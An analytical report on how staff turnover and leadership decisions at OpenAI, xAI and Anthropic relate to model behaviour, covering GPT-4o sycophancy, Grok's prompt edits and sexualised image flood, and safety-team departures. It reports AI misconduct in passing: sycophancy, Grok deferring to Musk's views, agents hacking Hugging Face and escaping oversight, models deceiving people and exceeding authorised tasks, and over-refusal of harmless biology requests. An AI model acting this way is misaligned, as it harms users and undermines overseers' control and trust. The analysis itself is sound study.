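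OpenAI still has people working on its models' personality. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, online in August 2026, is for a Personality & Model Behavior team within post-training. A similar advertisement is for a team that shapes ChatGPT's default character using human data, reward models and evaluations. HH illustrates a risk of having one team build both the rewards and the evaluations. If the team wrongly believes that users benefit from constant encouragement, it may reward encouragement in training and then give the model a high score for it in its evaluations.

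### From GPT-5 to Code Orange

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Many users found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but quickly restored it for paying subscribers after a strong backlash, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because it found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

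In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told the Times that he wrote to staff that the company was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach.

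The next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, were warmer. OpenAI's leaders told investors in early 2026 that these updates had helped ChatGPT's growth recover, according to The Information. Users' complaints and the Code Orange give a documented commercial reason for the change, which OpenAI would have had whether or not it had moved the Model Behavior team. Comparing the models from before and after the merger would therefore not by itself show that the move had made ChatGPT friendlier.

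Turnover at the top can't explain ChatGPT's changes from flattering to guarded and back towards warm, because Altman and Turley kept their jobs throughout. Simo's arrival that summer may have had some influence, since a former head of Facebook might be expected to care about daily use. But OpenAI had valued return visits for years, and soon after GPT-5's launch it was already making the model warmer in response to complaints. Different leaders might still have responded differently to the same complaints.

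## Case report: Grok's instructions and image safeguards, 2025 to 2026

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has had the same owner throughout while losing many of its senior staff. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, merged it with the social network X (formerly Twitter) in March 2025 and with the rocket company SpaceX early in 2026. Grok's political answers shifted several times in 2025 because someone had edited its system prompt, which xAI leaves open for users to read. At the end of that year Grok began producing sexual images of real people in huge numbers, a few weeks after three senior employees responsible for safety and behaviour had announced that they were leaving. It would be easy to blame the images on those departures, but the order of events makes that hard to sustain.

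### Two edits that xAI blamed on employees

In February 2025 users found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

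The newcomer who added the line seems more likely to have been guessing at what xAI wanted than following habits learned at OpenAI, though at face value the case fits the new-values route. Musk was feuding openly with OpenAI's executives, so it is hard to see why a habit learned there would lead anyone to protect him. The week before, Grok had told users that both Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, and Babuschkin had called that a "really terrible and bad failure". Anyone at xAI who had just seen this had a reason to want fewer hostile answers about the two men, wherever they had worked before.

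Babuschkin's statement is also weak evidence about who was responsible, because xAI would probably have given much the same explanation if Musk had asked for the line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company in this position blames an employee 95% of the time when the employee acted alone and 80% of the time when the owner gave the order. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the employee acted alone should then move only to about 54% on hearing the employee blamed. The employee is anonymous, so nobody can ask for their side. An edit history and any messages about the line would be much stronger evidence.

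Babuschkin may be sincere but wrong. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, told the Washington Post that Musk often showed her messages asking xAI's engineers to make Grok "more 'based'" (roughly, bolder and less apologetic). She is in a custody dispute with Musk, which is a reason for caution. But if Musk does write to engineers directly, a co-founder might not know what he has asked them to do.

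The part of the explanation that embarrasses xAI is easier to believe. According to Babuschkin, one recent hire could rewrite Grok's instructions without anyone else checking them. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a similar incident in May 2025, when a staff member acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa. Grok repeated it in public before xAI disabled the instruction. If both stories are true, xAI still had no effective check on prompt edits three months after the first incident. In that case, almost any employee with access could have changed Grok's behaviour within hours, even without a wave of departures. If the stories are false, someone more senior probably asked for the edits, and turnover had little to do with them.

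### Musk's complaints and the July edits

In June 2025 an X user objected to Grok's reply that right-wing violence in the United States tends to be more deadly, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July the prompt told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. It also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. In early July Grok praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader and called itself "MechaHitler".

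| Date in 2025 | Edit to the prompt | What happened next | Person connected with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | xAI removed the line after users found it | An unnamed recent hire, according to xAI |
| May | A warning about "white genocide" in South Africa | xAI disabled it after Grok repeated the idea | An unnamed staff member |
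| By 6 July | Give "politically incorrect" answers | xAI apologised for the posts about Hitler and withdrew the line for a time | Musk, who had promised a fix in June |
| 11 July | Act more independently and do not blindly trust the mainstream media | More answers moved to the right | Nobody named |
| 15 July | Return to an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers | | Nobody named |

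WUSF (2025) reports another answer that changed after Musk complained. When a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok then named low fertility rates instead, which is also Musk's view.

The matching edit followed a complaint and a public promise from Musk, which makes this better evidence than a change blamed on an anonymous culprit. The public posts still do not show who wrote the "politically incorrect" line, and an engineer who had read them might have written it unasked. This uncertainty hardly matters for the question of staffing, because Musk had owned the company for two years and turnover is far too slow to explain why the prompt changed direction repeatedly between 6 and 15 July.

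Musk's opinions could also influence Grok's answers without anyone editing the prompt. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views* reports that when users asked Grok 4, released that July, about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas, then answered "Israel". In its visible reasoning, it wrote that Musk's stance might be relevant "given his influence". Simon Willison and two others saw this behaviour, but another user saw Grok look up its own previously reported positions instead and choose "Palestine". If Musk changed his mind about a subject, Grok's answer might change too, even if the prompt and the staff stayed the same.

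### Running the old prompts again

Because xAI was changing several things in mid-2025, including the model itself, the New York Times ran a replay test (running a model with archived settings) to isolate the effect of the prompt edits. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They did this through Grok's API, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date. If the underlying model is the same in every run, a consistent difference between two sets of answers must come from the prompt. Chance can still alter a single answer, but the test covered thousands of them.

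FlowingData quotes the finding that by 11 July the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* describes the same split. The Decoder writes only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, omitting the shift to the left, which is the most surprising part of the finding.

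More than half of the 41 questions means at least 21, and a third is about 14. If each question that moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about 31% of the time, so the count alone is modest evidence of an overall shift to the right. The division by subject and the individual answers are more informative. One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents.

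The replay can show what an edit did to Grok's answers, but those answers are a poor guide to what the edit's author intended. Musk presumably did not want Grok to move left on abortion, and presumably no one at xAI wanted it to praise Hitler. The model has to interpret a short instruction such as "be politically incorrect" across thousands of subjects, and the person who writes it cannot foresee all the results.

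xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, which the Times put through the same questions. It gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This supports the conclusion that the slant came mainly from the prompt and not from the ratings or documents used in training. If xAI had replaced all its raters that spring, the version for businesses should have changed as well.

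Replays recreate old behaviour only as far as the model behind the API matches the one the public was using, which becomes a bigger problem as time passes. In June, Grok annoyed Musk with a definite statement about right-wing violence, but in the replay the May prompt produced a refusal to answer. A differently worded question, an edit to the prompt between May and June, or a change in the model could explain the difference. The method also can't identify who wrote the prompt, because Grok would give the same answers to the 41 questions whether Musk, Babuschkin or a new hire had typed it.

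### Looser limits on sexual content

The closest thing to a staff change before the July edits was Musk's return to the office. He left a role in the US government in May 2025 and became a constant presence at xAI, sometimes sleeping there, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The investigation drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. At meetings Musk promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok. An owner who starts attending every meeting can change who makes decisions as much as a new chief executive can. But the first sign of a looser policy on sexual content came some weeks before Musk officially left the government, when xAI asked its human data team to sign a waiver accepting exposure to disturbing and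 sexual material.

The human data team oversees hundreds of raters, whom xAI calls "AI tutors". The company originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 this had changed. One person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nude images was fine, and the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. In a note, human resources also told the human data team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material.

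xAI was now selecting raters partly by their tolerance for such content. That might look like new employees bringing new values, but here the strategy came first and the company hired people who could carry it out. The experiments on raters suggest that the choice of people can alter a model somewhat. Telling all the raters to label a kind of material they used to skip probably had a larger effect.

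The product reflected the same strategy. That summer xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. xAI instructed Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's complete devotion, and it instructed another companion to leave users "wanting more right now". These instructions were prompts, so they took effect at once.

Grok was already editing photographs to undress people. The person who worked on the image generator often saw such requests from the spring onwards and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. This is one person's recollection. The rules for raters were changing at about the start of that period, so Grok may have learned to comply from the new ratings. Alternatively, it may never have been trained to refuse.

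### Departures and the flood of images

*Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* (Gold, CNN, January 2026) names the three people who announced in December that they were leaving xAI. Vincent Stark was head of product safety, Norman Mu led safety work in post-training and reasoning, and Alex Chen led post-training for personality and behaviour. Around the same time, Musk met with staff from several teams and "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Imagine, Grok's image and video generator.

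| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | xAI asks staff to sign the waiver; a worker begins to see frequent requests to undress people |
| June 2025 | A post on X about Grok editing photographs of real women in this way gets more than 27 million views |
| By summer 2025 | xAI allows raters to label sexual material |
| November 2025 | The Information reports that X has laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety |
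| Early December 2025 | Stark, Mu and Chen announce their departures |
| December 2025 | xAI merges its image-editing tools into X |
| 29 December to 8 January | Grok produces an estimated 3 million sexualised images |
| 9 January 2026 | xAI limits image generation to paying users |
| 15 January 2026 | xAI restricts the editing of images of real people |

The departures cannot have started the loosening, because it was under way at least half a year earlier. They also came too late to have affected Grok through its training. Mu and Chen worked on post-training, where a departure usually takes weeks or months to affect a released model, and the surge began within the same month. Stark's departure is more likely to have mattered, because someone in charge of product safety might have delayed the launch on X or insisted on a filter. The Post dates that launch only to December, so it is unclear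 whether all three were still at xAI when the company decided to launch.

In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, a former employee blamed Grok's turn to sexual content partly on xAI letting its safety team go, which they said left little or no safety review. If the remark refers to December, it gets the order of events wrong. It could refer to earlier departures that the public record does not date, and each of those would matter in such a small team. But the waiver and the new rules for raters were decisions about what Grok should learn to produce, and a lack of reviewers might explain why nobody stopped those decisions but not why anyone proposed them.

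The large number of sexual images probably had more to do with the launch of the editing tools on X than with Grok refusing fewer requests. David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that merging the tools into X let sexual images spread at unprecedented speed and scale. Anyone with an account could now reply to a stranger's photograph, ask Grok to change the clothes, and have the result appear in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced 3 million images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. That is about 270,000 images a day, which would take some 300,000 daily requests if Grok still complied with 90% of them. Its refusal rate need not have changed, so a researcher who tested it with the same prompts in June and in January might have found no difference.

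Other counts differ in size but also show many sexualised images. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of nearly 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour in early January, below the higher estimate of about 11,000. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined more than 20,000 randomly chosen images from the week to 1 January. Of those that showed people, 53% showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similarly little clothing.

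### What thin staffing could explain

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, according to two of the Post's sources, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users late in the year. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so a larger team with the same task might also have paid little attention to bikini images.

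Safety staff at X noticed the fault and repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. In the launch review formula, *p* was high and *w* was very low, so hiring dozens of testers would have made little difference while Musk considered the existing limits excessive.

The structure of the two companies made the problem worse. X and xAI had merged in March 2025, yet safety staff at X found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact. Sources at the companies told Gold that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. X's system for finding child abuse material mostly compared uploads with a database of known illegal images, so it would not match a newly edited picture. This resembles what Conway's law would predict, because one group built a tool for making images while another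 maintained a filter designed for known ones, and the two had no settled way to communicate.

Thin staffing may also have slowed the response, though the evidence for this is mixed. About two weeks passed between the late-December surge and the limit to paying users, and the restriction on editing images of real people took almost another week. On 1 January an xAI employee told a user that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. But xAI had removed embarrassing prompt lines quickly in February, May and July, and turning off image editing altogether would not have needed a large team. Building a good filter is harder. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that a system can check whether images show children and respond more cautiously if they do, but that this means slower replies, more computation and some wrongly refused requests. A company would take longer to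 build such a filter if it had few safety engineers, or if it did not want to accept these drawbacks.

The first measures worked poorly. Common Sense Media found in mid-January that it was still relatively easy to produce revealing fake images, even with a free account and without sophisticated tricks. The Post found that users in the United States could still make such images in the Grok app after X announced a block "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal". Leaving this gap looks more like a choice than a result of having too few engineers.

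### Musk's reply and the dispute over who resisted safety

Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, and that when "adversarial hacking" of prompts got around this, xAI fixed the bug at once. He also warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X's safety account said X removed such material, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police. xAI replied to CNN's questions with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies", and neither Musk nor the companies answered the Post's questions.

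Musk's denial and the published estimates can both be accurate, because he denied knowing of naked images and the estimate of 23,000 is for sexualised ones. That estimate would include an image of a child in a bikini and a sexual pose. The claim about hacking is harder to accept, because requests as plain as "put her in a bikini" worked, and the worker's estimate of 90% compliance concerns ordinary requests seen months earlier. xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, but Grok did not follow it, just as OpenAI's model did not follow the company's rule against sycophancy.

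Several former employees hold Musk personally responsible. One source told CNN that Musk had been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok for a long time. According to The Decoder, a former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company, and said Musk had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship.

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, gives a different account in a lawsuit. Kim claims that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, ignored those directives. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Kim's allegation that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to xAI's leaders on safety. No court has ruled on the claims. Kim also has a reason to describe Musk as an ally,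 because his complaint about being dismissed is stronger if he was following the owner's wishes.

The accounts may be about different risks. Kim's complaint mentions discrimination and weapons of mass destruction, and Musk could have wanted tests for those while also wanting fewer limits on nudity. If Ba was the obstacle, Grok should have become safer after Ba left in February 2026.

Musk's wish for a popular and less restricted chatbot is a plausible common cause of the new rules for raters, the companions and the launch on X, and it may have driven safety staff away too. The Decoder reports that many people at xAI had grown disillusioned with the focus on sexual content. But none of the reports gives Stark's, Mu's or Chen's own reasons for leaving, so their departures fit this explanation without confirming it. The company also had a commercial reason to move slowly, since Grok's average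 daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December.

### After the merger with SpaceX

After the scandal xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one building models to detect abuse and threats to children and another managing work with law enforcement. At almost the same time it lost more of its leaders. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two co-founders and at least six other researchers left within a few weeks of the merger with SpaceX. One of the two co-founders was Ba, who had led both research and safety. Four others had left earlier, so only six of the original twelve remained. Musk presented the changes as a reorganisation into four areas: the main Grok model and voice, coding, Imagine, and a project to imitate the work of whole companies. None of the four was devoted to safety, though each may have had safety staff.

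Musk wrote in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that investors complained that SpaceX's stock market filing left out this post. Later reports of staff changes concern other teams. In June, Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite internet service, replaced Diego Pasini as head of xAI's human data team (Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team*, 2026). Pasini had been at xAI for a year and a half. The team's rules on sexual material changed in 2025, so it would be a good place to look for an effect of new management. A researcher would need Grok's answers from before June and from several months afterwards.

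There is much less evidence about Grok's behaviour after the merger than about xAI's staff. Common Sense Media finished testing on 22 January, too early to catch any effect of new hires or of Ba's departure. xAI said by February that it had updated Grok to block sexual images of people who had not consented. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) describes a filing in which SpaceX told investors that inquiries into such images could lead to a loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". Gizmodo reports that SpaceX also listed Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode as risks when it published its filing in May. Grok therefore still had both modes after xAI had gained a new parent company and lost half its founders. This suggests that Ba was not the main obstacle to a tamer product, although a company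 can keep an explicit mode and still improve its checks for children and real people.

A much larger cut came in November 2026, when about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine lost their jobs within a week, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. 界面's *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, adds that a few employees remain to keep the tool running and that it is still open to users. If lost knowledge matters, its effects should show here, because users will find new wordings that get past the filters and few of the remaining staff know how the filters work. Any decline should therefore be gradual and begin with requests that the full team had not anticipated.

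A European ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect about three weeks after those layoffs, so the effect of the layoffs will be hard to isolate. The European Commission's investigation of X is also still open. Vergnolle points out that X has published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and that in one of them X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". If Grok refuses more image requests in Europe this winter, the ban is the more likely reason. Comparing Europe with countries that have no such law would help to separate the effects of the ban and the layoffs, because the layoffs affected the tool everywhere.

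## Testimony and staffing records: safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic employ far more safety staff than xAI, and several who left have publicly explained why, so these two companies should provide better evidence of what happens to models when safety staff leave. Journalists have dated most of the departures to within a few days, but for most of them, nobody has published any evidence that a model's answers changed afterwards or that the company released something it would once have held back.

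### Departures, reorganisations and release decisions

| Date | Company | Staff change | Documented change in model behaviour or release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave; the superalignment team ends | None published (GPT-4o came out earlier the same week) |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Miles Brundage leaves; the AGI readiness team ends | None published |
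| January 2026 | OpenAI | The company fires Ryan Beiermeister, who opposed adult content in ChatGPT | OpenAI postpones the feature and reportedly shelves it in March |
| 9 February 2026 | Anthropic | Mrinank Sharma resigns | Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, refuses more harmless biology requests; no known link |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | The mission alignment team ends | None published |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Johannes Heidecke leaves; safety teams move under a research vice president | None published before August |
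| End of July 2026 | OpenAI | Preparedness work moves into existing teams; OpenAI denies disbanding the team | In early August OpenAI slows its next model because of its hacking ability |
| 8 September 2026 | Anthropic | Jacob Coxon resigns | None published that month |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 3 October 2026 | OpenAI | News of David Robinson's resignation | OpenAI releases a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |
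| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | | Anthropic delays training its next model |

"None published" is a weak finding, since few researchers were giving these companies' models the same prompts before and after each event.

The teams also did different jobs. OpenAI set up the superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The AGI readiness team advised on how well prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AI that matches people at most work. The small mission alignment team explained the company's mission to staff and the public. As far as outsiders know, none of these teams wrote ChatGPT's rules or made its launch decisions, so there is little reason to expect closing them changed what ChatGPT refused a few months later. The models of 2026 might have been safer if the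 superalignment team had finished its research, but nobody can measure that.

Heidecke's job was much closer to the product. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that it covered model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. His departure was more likely than most at OpenAI to affect a model, but it is also one of the most recent.

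Lists of departures leave out arrivals, which makes the losses look larger than they are. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 to do what Fortune (2024) described as basically the same job. Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in February 2026 and took charge of preparedness there, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Anyone counting only departures would record two losses, although both people kept working on safety at a leading company.

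### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Beiermeister ran the OpenAI team that writes the rules for how people may use its products, until OpenAI fired her in January 2026. In October 2025 Altman had announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age, starting that December. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that Beiermeister had told colleagues she opposed this "adult mode". She feared that it would harm some users, and doubted that OpenAI could block material involving child exploitation or keep adult content away from teenagers.

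OpenAI and Beiermeister disagree about why she left. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague and said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised at work. She told the Journal that the discrimination accusation was "absolutely false". An outsider would need the complaint itself and the date managers first saw it to judge between them.

The dismissal does not appear to have loosened ChatGPT's rules. OpenAI missed the December date for adult mode and then postponed it again. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. If Beiermeister had been the main obstacle, adult mode should have launched soon after she left. Either other people with more power shared her doubts, or the company lost interest for commercial reasons. The commercial explanation is plausible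 too, because The Next Web reports that Altman has told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business, and OpenAI has closed its video app, Sora.

This is one of the few disputes in which a departing employee objected to a specific feature, so anyone could later check what happened to it. That outcome doesn't settle whether OpenAI punished her for objecting, because a company can dismiss a critic unfairly and then take the critic's advice.

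### Complaints about culture and complaints about models

Most people who have left in protest describe how their company sets priorities. Leike wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety culture and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. If the team was already short of computing power, closing the team may have changed less than the announcement suggested.

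Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote in his resignation letter of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), and mentioned bioterrorism among his concerns. He gave no specific reason for leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) points out. At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), but their reasons varied, so their departures don't all support the same complaint.

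Sharma's letter doesn't mention any model or test, but his team researched safeguards, and that work could affect how Claude handles requests about dangerous biology. Claude Opus 4.7 came out about two months after he left, and its extra refusals in Weidener and colleagues' biology test were evidently of harmless requests. This is a different problem from the weakened safeguards one might fear from his letter. The loss of someone who knew how to keep the safeguards precise could explain the extra refusals, but a deliberate tightening would explain them at least as well, and two months is a short time for a departure to affect a model. The refusals may also have come from a separate system, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Sharma's team worked on it.

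Coxon made a broader charge against OpenAI and Anthropic in September, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not really taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to win the race because no rival would be as careful.

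Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, and it removes one obvious motive for talking up the technology. It doesn't make him better informed, though. A pretraining researcher is well placed to see how fast a company is trying to move, but less able to judge whether its launch review is getting worse.

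Anthropic hardly contested the charge. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, then explained how the company would keep building, according to the software blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei had already admitted in February that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits.

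Two current Anthropic employees also backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers have only methods that "can nudge AIs towards better behavior". These statements are stronger evidence than most complaints from former staff, because both employees have something to lose by making them. They confirm that the work is dangerous and the methods are poor, but neither employee wrote that Anthropic's safeguards had become weaker, or that losing colleagues had weakened them.

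Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, comes closer to discussing what models have done. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) cites hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic models that tricked people on the internet. He thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. He blames competition, which in his view pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. On this view, competition both makes companies careless and drives worried people out, and the incidents would have happened even if everyone had stayed.

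Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, and pointed to its failure to stop its AI going rogue during testing (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wants AI companies to have layers of backup, as nuclear power stations do, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

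That answer lists improvements and does not dispute the failure. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face weeks before the company split up its preparedness work, so that reorganisation cannot have caused the attack. Earlier departures might have contributed. According to The Next Web, the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it, and with more people watching its test systems, the company might have noticed sooner. Nobody has published how many people were watching, or whether that number had fallen.

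### Safety work inside research teams

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke as interim head of safety systems. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

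A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web repeated the report, then added OpenAI's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Next Web admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing, but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

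The two sides disagree less than the headlines imply. Both describe separate leaders for separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro stayed, with a narrower role covering the risks of AI that improves itself. The two sides still dispute whether people who work in different teams under one head of safety amount to a team. Who compares the results across subject areas, and who can then stop a launch, matters more for a model's behaviour.

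There is a good case for the new arrangement. Colleagues can file warnings with a central safety team and then forget them, and the people who write the team's assessments may not know the models well. Specialists who sit next to the engineers can see a fault while the model is still in training. The Longford accident gives some support to this, because the company there had moved its engineers away from the operators who needed their knowledge, whereas OpenAI is moving its specialists closer to the engineers.

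The objections to the change are mostly about authority. The specialists now answer, through Jain and Glaese, to people who are also responsible for producing new models. When a separate team recommends a delay, regulators, reporters and other staff can see who made the decision. When the recommendation comes from inside a research team, a manager may decide before anyone else hears of it. The Next Web also warns that no single team has a complete view of the risks, which is a problem when risks cross subjects. For example, an AI system that is good at hacking could use that skill to obtain the computing power it needs to improve itself. OpenAI's reply partly addresses this concern, since one named person receives all the results, but Jain was an interim appointment and one person can review only a limited amount.

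The launch review formula gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving testers into research raises the chance of spotting a serious fault from 60% to 80%. The company is then more likely to stop a faulty launch, unless the move also cuts the chance that a warning stops a launch by a quarter or more. If that chance was 90% before, it would have to stay above about 68%. A change of that size is possible in either direction, so the organisation chart alone doesn't show whether models will become safer. OpenAI had already made a similar change with its Model Behavior team in 2025, and nobody has measured the result of that one either.

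OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and this commercial pressure makes the critics' reading of the changes more plausible. The company calls the changes streamlining. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left during the year, and the Financial Times reported that repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff. So many departures and reshuffles could do harm even if the final structure is good, because people no longer know whom to tell about a fault.

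### Decisions to slow down or hold back

Within twelve weeks of the news about Heidecke, OpenAI twice held back a dangerous model. If the changes of July 2026 had badly damaged its safeguards, the company should have become less willing to do so.

In early August OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's ability to hack had reached a critical threshold under the company's own rules. The Next Web observes that OpenAI did this just after splitting up the team most likely to have called for it, and that the company has not said who made the decision. The most natural explanation is that the written rule stayed in force after the team was split up. OpenAI first published its preparedness framework, which sets such thresholds, in 2023, and applied it in August. This supports the case for stability, but only over a few weeks, and the preparedness team had presumably produced the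 tests that measured the model's hacking ability.

The slowdown was also limited. Nolan reports that OpenAI began training another model on 28 August, one significantly more powerful than any it had released.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is stronger evidence. Jain, who had been in the job for less than three months, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. An unfavourable assessment stopped this launch seventeen months after OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, even though the mission alignment team was gone and the head of safety had been replaced. This suggests that *w*, the chance that a warning stops a release, had gone up.

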